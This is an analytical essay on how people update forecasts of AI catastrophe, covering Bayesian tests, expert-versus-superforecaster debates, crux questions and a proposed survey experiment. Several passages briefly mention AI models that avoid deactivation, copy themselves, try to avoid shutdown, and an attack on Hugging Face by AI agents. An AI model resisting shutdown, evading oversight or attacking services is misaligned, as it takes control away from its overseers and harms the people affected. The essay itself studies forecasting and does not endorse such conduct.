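Movement and uncertainty reduction can differ on a single path, but for a Bayesian they are equal on average. When a forecast changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian at p expects her next forecast to average p, so the expected value of p − q is zero, and so is the expected difference between movement and uncertainty reduction.

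A single person's sequence of beliefs is strong evidence against Bayesian updating only if its movement is extreme. For a Bayesian who starts at 10%, the chance of total movement above 1.64 is at most 5%. Someone alternating between 10% and 20% would need more than 82 round trips to exceed 1.64.

With many belief paths, researchers can test whether the average difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is zero, as Bayes' rule requires. Augenblick and Rabin did this with forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from more than 3,000 people, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Overreaction and base-rate neglect tend to produce too much movement, while underreaction produces too little. In a survey of workers' wage expectations, *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that movement was more than five times the fall in uncertainty.

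Noise also produces excess movement. If people's answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, each new forecast adds 0.0018 to expected movement, while a genuine change of 2 points adds only 0.0004. Brown and Chan concluded from simulations that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain their result, but researchers would have to check this again for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

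The test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all paths. If 200 panel members each changed their forecast by 2 percentage points a month, reaching that total would take just over three years. The paths would also not be independent, because members would respond to much of the same news.

For the same reason, the test doesn't work when everyone in an experiment reads the same essay. Suppose 400 people read an essay warning about AI risk and all move from 5% to 9%. Their uncertainty rises, so by the test's standard they moved far too much, even though all of them may have updated correctly. A Bayesian's updates average to zero across all the evidence she might have seen, but these 400 people all saw the same piece.

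A person can pass the test without considering any evidence. Someone who says 10% every month passes because their forecasts show no movement and no uncertainty reduction. The test also can't detect errors in updates that start from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

In the online post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa uses the same mathematics to estimate how often a forecast of AI catastrophe should change. If someone starts at 50%, moves in steps of one point and ends at 0% or 100%, the expected number of steps is 0.25 / 0.0001, or 2,500. With evidence spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. If they start at 10%, the expected number of steps is 900.

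Commenters objected that evidence may come in bursts. One described a person who puts the risk at 50%, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning before a catastrophe. In most weeks, this person should change their forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. Participants who rarely update may therefore be ignoring the news, or they may think little of it is informative.

### Predicting one's own updates

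Researchers can also ask people what they expect to believe later. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that people should see at most a 50% chance that their probability of AI catastrophe will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Suppose someone whose current estimate is 5% sees a 60% chance that it will be 10% or higher next year. Their expected estimate for next year is then at least 6%, so their current estimate should also be at least 6%.

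No such limit applies to halving. Someone at 10% can, without contradiction, see a 60% chance of falling to 5%, as long as they also see a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. People can also reasonably think their forecast will probably move in a particular direction. For example, someone who sees an 80% chance that advanced AI will be built, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, has a forecast of 8%. Their forecast will probably rise to 10% when the AI is built, but there is a 20% chance that it won't be built and the forecast will fall to zero.

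A study could use this rule by asking participants, just before they read an essay warning about AI risk, what they expect their forecast to be afterward. Someone who forecasts 5% and expects to move to 8% is predicting that the essay will persuade them more than it should. They already know it will be a warning, so their forecast should change only if the essay is better or worse than they expected.

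### When the researcher picked the essay

Participants may also realise that the researcher looked for a persuasive essay. Suppose any one essay has a 30% chance of being this persuasive if AI catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The more essays the researcher looked through, the less it means that one of them was persuasive:

| Essays searched | Chance of finding one, if catastrophe is coming | Chance of finding one, if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast of someone who started at 5% |
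|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 13.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 2.2 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 1.0 | 5.0% |

A participant who assumes that the researcher chose the best of 50 essays should barely change their belief, even if the essay is excellent, so a small update from this participant is not a sign of closed-mindedness.

How much readers should discount an essay depends on the kind of case it makes. If it describes three experiments in which AI systems behaved dangerously, readers need to know how many other experiments the author left out. The author's selection matters less for a logical argument that readers can check themselves. A valid argument they had never considered can be a good reason to update, even if it comes from a very biased source.

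In practice, people may discount too little for selection. Benjamin cites research concluding that people tend to overlook it and treat the examples they see as representative. To test this with AI risk, a researcher could collect four essays warning about the risk and have other people rate their persuasiveness. The researcher then truthfully tells one group that a computer drew their essay at random, and another group that they will read the highest-rated of the four. About a quarter of the first group will get that same essay by chance. Using the numbers in the table, their estimates should rise from 5% to 13.6%, while the second group's should rise only to 10.4%. If the two increases are equal, participants probably aren't allowing for the selection.

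### Motivated reasoning and differing trust

When sceptics dismiss a warning that worried people find convincing, either side may be accused of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* defines this by contrast with a simple Bayesian model. In politics, according to the project, people with this bias seek out and credit information that suits their ideology, so they stay divided despite evidence that should bring them together.

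Unbiased people can update by different amounts on the same evidence if they differ in how much they trust its source. Suppose an AI safety organisation publishes an alarming report. If the organisation is reliable, it would publish such a report 60% of the time in a world headed for catastrophe and 20% of the time in a safe one. If it is unreliable, it would publish one in either world. A worried reader who gives it a 90% chance of being reliable should use a likelihood ratio of 2.3, while a sceptic who gives it a 20% chance should use 1.1. The worried reader will therefore update far more.

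Their difference in trust may itself come from their priors. Suppose both readers initially give another organisation a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one would raise the alarm half the time whatever the truth. One reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and the other, a sceptic, puts it at 1%. After an alarming report, the first should lower the chance that the organisation is reliable to 44%, and the sceptic should lower it to 29%. The sceptic will then give less weight to what the organisation says about other subjects. Asking participants to rate an essay's quality therefore can't identify motivated reasoning, since a Bayesian sceptic would also give an alarming essay a lower rating.

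Measuring trust beforehand and adjusting for it doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) examines how wanting to reach one conclusion can distort related beliefs, such as whether a newspaper is biased. A sceptic might distrust AI safety organisations for good reasons, or because distrusting them makes it easier to stay a sceptic.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated motives from priors. Participants gave their median estimate of a quantity, the value that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that their estimate was too high or too low, and they judged whether the source was truthful. A Bayesian should learn nothing about the source from either message, because both seemed equally likely to be true. On subjects including immigration, crime and climate change, Thaler found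 that participants' judgements instead depended on their politics.

For AI risk, participants could estimate the median forecast of extinction that experts gave in the 2022 tournament. If worried participants tend to believe a source that says the forecast is higher than their estimate, and sceptics tend to believe one that says it is lower, neither group's prior can easily explain the pattern, but rounding could. A sceptic whose true median is 7% but who answers 10% has a good reason to believe that the forecast is lower than 10%.

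It is also less clear what people want to be true about AI than about a political party. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for years may want to be proved right, but presumably also wants to live. The first motive would make worried people believe the risk is higher, while the second would make everyone believe it is lower. Many psychologists think people respond more to good news than to bad, but Benjamin finds the evidence on this from economics experiments "rather muddy".

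*Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, compared people's updates with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the benchmark, and the study found little evidence for the suspicion that intelligent people are especially good at arguing themselves into the conclusion they want. This is a reason to be cautious about the suggestion that machine learning experts ignored short readings on AI risk out of defensiveness.

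## Debates between people who disagree, and the questions that would change their minds

Debates, unlike essays, let people question an argument and hear the reply. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised two debates about AI risk, in 2022 and 2023. The participants were well informed, argued for weeks or months, and recorded probabilities along the way. Both times, the two sides still disagreed strongly at the end.

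### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Institute, and they moved from forecasting alone to debating in teams over the four stages described earlier. The organisers gave them an incentive to share persuasive arguments as well as to forecast accurately. Forecasters who gain only by outperforming everyone else have a reason to keep good arguments private. An incentive to persuade removes that reason, though it may also reward arguments that sound better than they are.

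These were the final medians for disasters caused by AI before 2100:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI. Karger and colleagues found that months of discussion had not moved either side much. However, participants had many other subjects to discuss, and *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that a couple of months of such discussion was too little for even a clever person to absorb the arguments about AI.

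### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Institute's next project was an adversarial collaboration on AI, in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

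For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. As extra preparation, the sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

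Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or the unrecoverable collapse described earlier:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The shifts were more similar in log-odds, with the sceptics' median rising by 0.18 and the concerned group's falling by 0.29. But it is hard to say that the sceptics as a group moved toward the other side, because their mean fell, and five of them raised their forecasts while four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

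Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and nobody raised theirs. Three credited policy responses to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react. A fourth had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. The sixth gave no reason. The point about other species could have come up in a debate, but these people would probably have heard the policy news without one.

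### Why the two sides stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues consider their project moderate evidence against the idea that people disagree because they haven't engaged with each other. At the end, the concerned participants and the sceptics each listed the best arguments for both sides, and their lists mostly matched. For example, both groups included the sceptical arguments that killing every human is difficult and that the case for AI risk relies more on theory than on observed events.

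This evidence is weaker than it looks because the project tested further debate on sceptics who had already shown that they were hard to persuade. Someone whom the tournament had persuaded to go from 0.5% to 5% would not have qualified as a sceptic. Listing an opponent's arguments is also a modest test of understanding, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

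Karger and colleagues offer another explanation for the tournament's result: people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

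Both patterns have innocent explanations. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. People can also overestimate how many others share their view simply by treating it as evidence of what others think. Neither pattern explains why the superforecasters didn't change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the questions that have resolved so far don't show which side was reasoning badly.

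Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and they expected humans to fare badly once AI became much more capable than humans. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

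This explanation seems plausible, and it fits the experts' higher forecasts for other extinction risks in the tournament. But nobody measured the participants' worldviews separately from their opinions about AI, so "worldview" may just be a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for. A better test would be to ask people beforehand about unrelated subjects, such as how often theoretical predictions about new technologies turn out right. If their answers predicted who would update during a debate about AI, the explanation would have independent support.

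Some of the disagreement is about speed. Both groups thought that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. This fits their forecasts for the next thousand years, which, as noted earlier, were much closer together.

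The two groups still disagree about this century when the question includes catastrophes that many people would survive. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so the disagreement may matter less for policy than these medians suggest.

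### A debate experiment with a comparison group

The 2023 project can't show how the debate affected anyone's forecast, because all 22 people took part in it and there was no control group. The concerned participants might have become equally hopeful just by following the news, in which case the debate had no effect on them. The debate may also have reassured the sceptics, if the news would otherwise have made them more worried. The published medians are compatible with either possibility.

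Choosing people for their extreme opinions can also make a gap appear to shrink, since extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people are asked again. This was probably a minor problem in 2023. The organisers selected the sceptics on forecasts from the previous year and then asked for new ones at the start, so most of this change should have happened before the debate began. They selected the concerned participants mainly on recommendation. The more serious problem with this selection is that the results may not apply to people with moderate views, who might be much easier to persuade.

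A randomised version could recruit sceptics and concerned people, match them in pairs, and randomly assign each pair to one of four arms. In the first, the two people debate each other. In the others, each person talks to someone from their own side, reads the other side's arguments alone, or joins a waiting list and debates later. Everyone forecasts on the same dates. These results are invented:

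| Arm | Gap at start | Gap after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with an opponent | 24 points | 17 points |
| Discussion with an ally | 24 points | 23 points |
| Reading alone | 24 points | 20 points |
| Waiting list | 24 points | 22 points |

A researcher who ran only the debates would report that the gap shrank by 7 points. But it also shrank by 2 points in the waiting-list group, so the debate itself closed it by 5. Reading the same arguments alone closed the gap by 2 points more than waiting did, so arguing with a person added 3. The researcher should also report each side's change separately, because a gap can close when only one side moves.

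If the concerned participants' changes have a standard deviation of 10 points and the sceptics' changes hardly vary, a study needs about 63 pairs in each of its two arms to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect. With 11 pairs in each arm, it could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. If participants worked as long as they did in 2023, the 63 debating pairs alone would work about 7,000 hours in total, so a randomised study would have to use shorter debates.

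*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) recruited people with mainstream and sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19 with one or two AI advisers. A study of AI risk could use human advisers in the same way. Comparing one adviser with two opposing ones would separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of talking to an informed person.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a human or an AI system and rated their agreement with a proposition before and after. Those who believed their opponent was an AI moved further toward the opponent's position. But participants reported this belief only after the debate, and they may have decided the opponent was an AI partly because of how the debate went. To test whether the opponent's reputation matters, researchers should randomly assign what participants hear about the opponent beforehand.

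### Scientists who work with their opponents

Scientists sometimes settle disputes by designing an experiment with a rival. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their rivals had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory was right under different conditions.

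None of the respondents said that the results supported the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. If rivals are equally likely to be right, some respondents should have had worse results than their opponents. Motivated reasoning might explain why none of them reported this, or scientists whose theories did badly may not have answered. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part.

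By a crude count, the AI forecasters changed their minds more often than the scientists, since 15 of the 22 ended with a different number for reasons other than a typing error. But a scientist who moved from 80% to 75% confidence might well have told Isch and colleagues that nothing had changed. The scientists could also run an experiment that both sides had agreed was fair, whereas the AI forecasters could only look for events that might settle part of their dispute by 2030.

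### Conditional forecasts

The participants and organisers of the 2023 project thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four fuller questions. For every crux, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, P(C), and the probability of an AI catastrophe if it was, P(U|C). The U stands for the "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers then calculated what each person should believe if the answer was no:

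P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

Asking participants for three probabilities and calculating the fourth saves time but can hide contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to 1% if it happened. Their estimate if it didn't happen would then have to be −0.125%, which is impossible. Asking for all four numbers and pointing out any conflict would let participants correct themselves.

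A conditional forecast doesn't show whether the crux would cause the change in risk. Strict US government rules for AI might make a catastrophe less likely, but they might also be a sign that AI had already done something alarming. A participant who would become more worried after such rules passed doesn't necessarily oppose them. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants gave this kind of all-things-considered forecast.

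People can also imagine different events when they read the same question. One crux was whether the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture one that barely meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they agreed about how dangerous each system would be.

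The table gives group medians for some of the most informative questions, so a row may not describe any one person. At the start, the median probability of catastrophe was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the sceptics. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes |
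|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own forecasts | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who study it closely accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

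A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but leave the sceptics' forecast unchanged. Evidence of dangerous abilities would multiply the sceptics' forecast by ten. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would assume that their peers had learned something important. That assumption is reasonable, but these questions explain the disagreement poorly because they don't reveal what would persuade the peers.

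Six questions made no difference to the median participant in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

### The value of information

A crux is useful to a person if the answer would change their forecast a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. Value of information combines these two criteria into one measure. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example typical of the best crux for a concerned participant. She puts the risk at 25% and thinks the crux event has a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't.

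Bayes' rule requires the two possible forecasts to average to her present one, and they do:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

There is a 20% chance that her estimate will fall by 18.8 points and an 80% chance that it will rise by 4.7 points. These changes average to zero, but the expected size of the change is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points.

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, and his best question is about a crux he gives a 20% chance of happening. He would raise his estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these estimates average to 1%, and the expected size of the change is only 0.95 percentage points. Almost any question would seem unimportant for him if its effect were measured in percentage points.

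The project therefore used a logarithmic measure. If p is the present forecast and q is the forecast after learning the answer, the information gained is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the same expression as the cost of a false report under the logarithmic scoring rule. It measures how much worse a person should expect to score if they learned the answer but kept their old forecast. The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers:

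value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

For the concerned participant, this is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the most that any question could be worth, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or 0.562 at her forecast of 25%, so her crux is worth 5.2% of the maximum. The sceptic's crux is worth 9.5% of his much lower maximum, although it would move his forecast only an eighth as many percentage points as her crux would move hers. These formulas reproduce the published percentages, whatever the base of the logarithm.

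The single best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. These figures are probably too high, because when people make dozens of rough forecasts, some questions will look informative by chance, and picking each person's best question favours those.

Participants answered the METR question twice with slightly different wording, which provided an incidental test of how rough their forecasts were. The concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe after a yes was 0.25% in the ten-minute version and 1% in the one-hour version. The extra time may have improved the answers, but differences this large make it risky to rank questions on ten-minute forecasts.

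### Questions that would narrow or widen the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer to agreement. Value of discrimination measures how much less they would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer. The question about METR did best on this measure. It would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, compared with seven pairs for the next best question.

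Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The method weights the two outcomes using the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives a combined probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, which is about 1 point (4.6%) smaller than the present gap.

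Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall of 5.35%, to 21.48 points. The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, based on how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For two forecasts, the sum of these gains is the difference between the probabilities times the difference between the log-odds. Blake and Yael's disagreement is now 0.227 × 5.00, or 1.13, and its expected value after the answer is 1.07, about 5.3% lower. Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have applied this percentage to the 22.7-point gap between the probabilities. The discrepancy is small, and about 95% of the disagreement would remain on either measure.

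Most of the expected convergence comes from the outcome in which METR doesn't find the dangerous abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried and moves closer to Blake's forecast. If METR does find them, Yael's forecast rises much further than Blake's, so the gap widens.

The 5% also warrants caution because the convergence in points comes entirely from Yael and Blake's disagreement about what METR will find. Using Yael's probability of 31.5% for the finding, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent person can't expect her forecast to move in a particular direction. Using Blake's probability of 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. If both had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap would not have changed.

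In a good convergent crux, therefore, people disagree about how likely an event is but agree on what the risk would be if it did or didn't happen. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether or not the growth happens, they will nearly agree about the risk afterward. None of the questions in the 2023 project came close to this.

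Some questions would be expected to widen disagreements. The most divisive was whether the alignment researchers would halve their forecasts. A concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30% and gave this a 20% chance. She would lower her forecast to 15% if it happened and raise it to about 34% if it didn't. A sceptic called Claire put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave the event a 1% chance and wouldn't change her forecast either way. If the chance of the event is about 5%, their combined estimate, the gap between them would be expected to grow from 30 to 33 percentage points, because the researchers probably won't halve their forecasts and Riley would then raise hers.

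### Interviewing experts to find better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find more informative questions by interviewing people one at a time. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to name events that would significantly change their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though for some events that chance was conditional on an earlier event.

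Each interview produces a tree of questions. For example, a person might first consider whether an AI system will seek power and force its developers to shut it down. If it does, the next question might be whether governments respond effectively. Each combination of answers leads to a different forecast of extinction. The 2023 collaboration had no forecasts for combinations of answers, and its figures of about 5% for separate questions can't simply be added up, since several might capture the same information.

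McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions with definite answers. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this wasn't statistically significant.

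The best interview question about 2030 asked whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale, for instance by keeping 5% of a country's voters out of a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Even learning the answer to the interview question would leave nearly all of a superforecaster's uncertainty in place.

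People on forecasting websites choose questions for many reasons, and few are trying to learn about extinction. The comparison shows that asking directly for informative questions works better than borrowing popular ones. It doesn't show that the interviews produced better questions than a careful researcher could write alone, which could be tested by adding an arm with questions written that way. All eight judges were superforecasters who were fairly sceptical about AI risk, and the experts seemed to find questions about alignment more informative than the judges did.

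### Whether people update as they said they would

Value of information depends on people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, and those predictions could easily be wrong. A sceptic may say that evidence of dangerous abilities would raise his forecast to 1%, and then, when the evidence appears, decide that the tests were flawed. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking such predictions when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. Most of the 2023 project's questions also resolve by then.

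It is hard to check whether people update as much as they predicted. Suppose METR doesn't find the three abilities by the end of 2030, and Yael then puts the risk at 21%. She had predicted a fall from 22.9% to 19.4%, so she has moved 1.9 of the 3.5 points, or 54%. But more than seven years of other news will also have affected her forecast. A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing people who predicted large changes with people who predicted small ones. If everyone reads the same news and updates as predicted, a person who expected to move 3 points further than someone else should move 3 points further.

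An experiment could show much sooner whether people update as much as they say they would. The researcher picks a question whose answer is already known, but only to a few people, such as whether a particular AI model tried to avoid shutdown in an obscure test. Participants estimate how likely this is and say what their forecast of AI existential risk would be in each case. The researcher then tells a random half of them the result and asks everyone to forecast again. If participants predicted that this result would raise their forecasts by 2 points on average, and those who learn it end up 1.1 points above the others, they updated about half as much as they said they would.

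Repeated surveys, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, can test whether people update as they said they would only if the surveys record conditional forecasts. When the Institute repeated its 2025 question about AI's impact, it found that answers had risen but had no earlier conditional forecasts to compare them with. The panel's 2026 forecasts of catastrophe are conditional on slow or rapid progress, so asking the same people again after 2030 would show whether their new forecasts match the ones they gave for the progress that occurred.

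An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, sooner than many forecasters expected. In the tournament, the median forecast for this was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. But in 2023, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't, so a sceptic whose forecast hardly changed after the medal would be behaving roughly as predicted.

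The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a more interesting case, because the sceptics had said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them more than theory. The attack doesn't by itself settle the METR question, which requires a testing group to conclude that models have all three abilities. But the Institute has the 22 participants' earlier forecasts and reasons, so it could ask the participants again now, before they know how the 2030 questions turn out, and see whether the sceptics' forecasts have risen.

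## A complete study worked through with numbers

Debates like those of 2022 and 2023 need participants who will work for weeks. A team of two or three people could instead run an online experiment to measure how a warning about AI catastrophe and a text arguing against such warnings change the public's forecasts. In this example, the team recruits 2,000 adults for about 20 minutes each and asks them to return a month later.

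### The protocol

Participants read a consent form, answer background questions and take two attention checks. The checks matter because many people don't read instructions. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conversations with AI about conspiracy theories, about a fifth of one sample ignored an instruction to pick two named websites. The checks and a question about familiarity with AI risk have to come before random assignment, because the assigned texts could affect the answers.

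Participants next give the two forecasts proposed earlier for a before-and-after study. The first is the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 1 January 2101. The second is the probability that AI will cause a permanent loss of human control by then without such a fall. The two events are mutually exclusive, so the sum of their probabilities is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is the study's main outcome. Participants type percentages and can use decimals. The survey then shows them the sum as a percentage and as "1 in X", and they confirm or correct it.

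Participants also make two shorter-term forecasts that the team can score. They estimate how likely each of two events is by 31 March 2027. In the first, METR reports an AI system that completes software tasks at least 50% longer than the record on the day the survey opens. In the second, the US, the UK or the EU restricts the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds. Participants answer both questions before and after reading. The team draws one of each participant's four answers at random and pays up to $1 for it according to its Brier score. Two questions are far too few to identify good forecasters, but they show whether a text also changes forecasts that participants are paid to get right.

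Participants then rank three titles by how much they would like to read the text: "Why AI could end humanity", "Why AI won't end humanity" and "How beekeepers bring a hive through winter". The texts are 1,000 words each and contain no probabilities. A worried researcher picks the warning and a sceptical one picks the reply. The survey software then assigns each participant to one of four arms:

| Arm | What participants read | Recruited | Expected to finish |
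|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The warning | 500 | 400 |
| Sceptical | The sceptical text | 500 | 400 |
| Unrelated | The beekeeping article | 500 | 400 |
| Choice | The warning or the beekeeping article, as they prefer | 500 | 400 |

The choice arm leaves out the sceptical text because the formulas for choosers work with only two options.

After reading, participants answer the same forecasting questions again, with the same wording. By contrast, *Just the Facts* introduces its second rating with "Now that you've had a chance to converse with the AI", which hints that the conversation should have made a difference. The team doesn't need to add filler to the survey so that people forget their first answers. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) randomly varied how much material came between the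 two questions and found that the amount made very little difference.

An attitude scale comes last, so that it can't influence the forecasts. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. In their first experiment, they asked two attitude questions, but the answers changed so little that they couldn't tell whether the system had failed or the questions had missed its effect. For the second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, they used seven sliders from 0 to 100 covering the issue's importance, spending on it, and willingness to oppose cuts. The same three topics would suit AI risk.

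A month later, participants answer the forecast questions again in what looks like a separate survey.

### What each comparison estimates

The last column of the next table gives the number of people who must finish in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5% level. These numbers hold if 40% of people prefer the warning to the beekeeping article.

| Comparison | Estimand | People per arm |
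|---|---|---|
| Warning arm − unrelated arm | Average effect of the warning on everyone in the sample | 141 |
| Sceptical arm − unrelated arm | Average effect of the sceptical text on everyone in the sample | 141 |
| Warning arm − unrelated arm, among people who ranked the warning above beekeeping | Effect of the warning on people who say they prefer it | 353 |
| (Choice arm − unrelated arm) / share who chose the warning | Effect of the warning on people who choose it | 882 |
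| (Warning arm − choice arm) / share who chose beekeeping | Effect of the warning on people who choose beekeeping | 392 |
| Warning arm − unrelated arm, after a month | Lasting effect on people who return | 200 |
| Warning arm − unrelated arm, attitude scale | Average effect of the warning on support for action | 392 |

The team makes the first two comparisons its main ones and treats the rest as secondary.

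### Where the sample sizes come from

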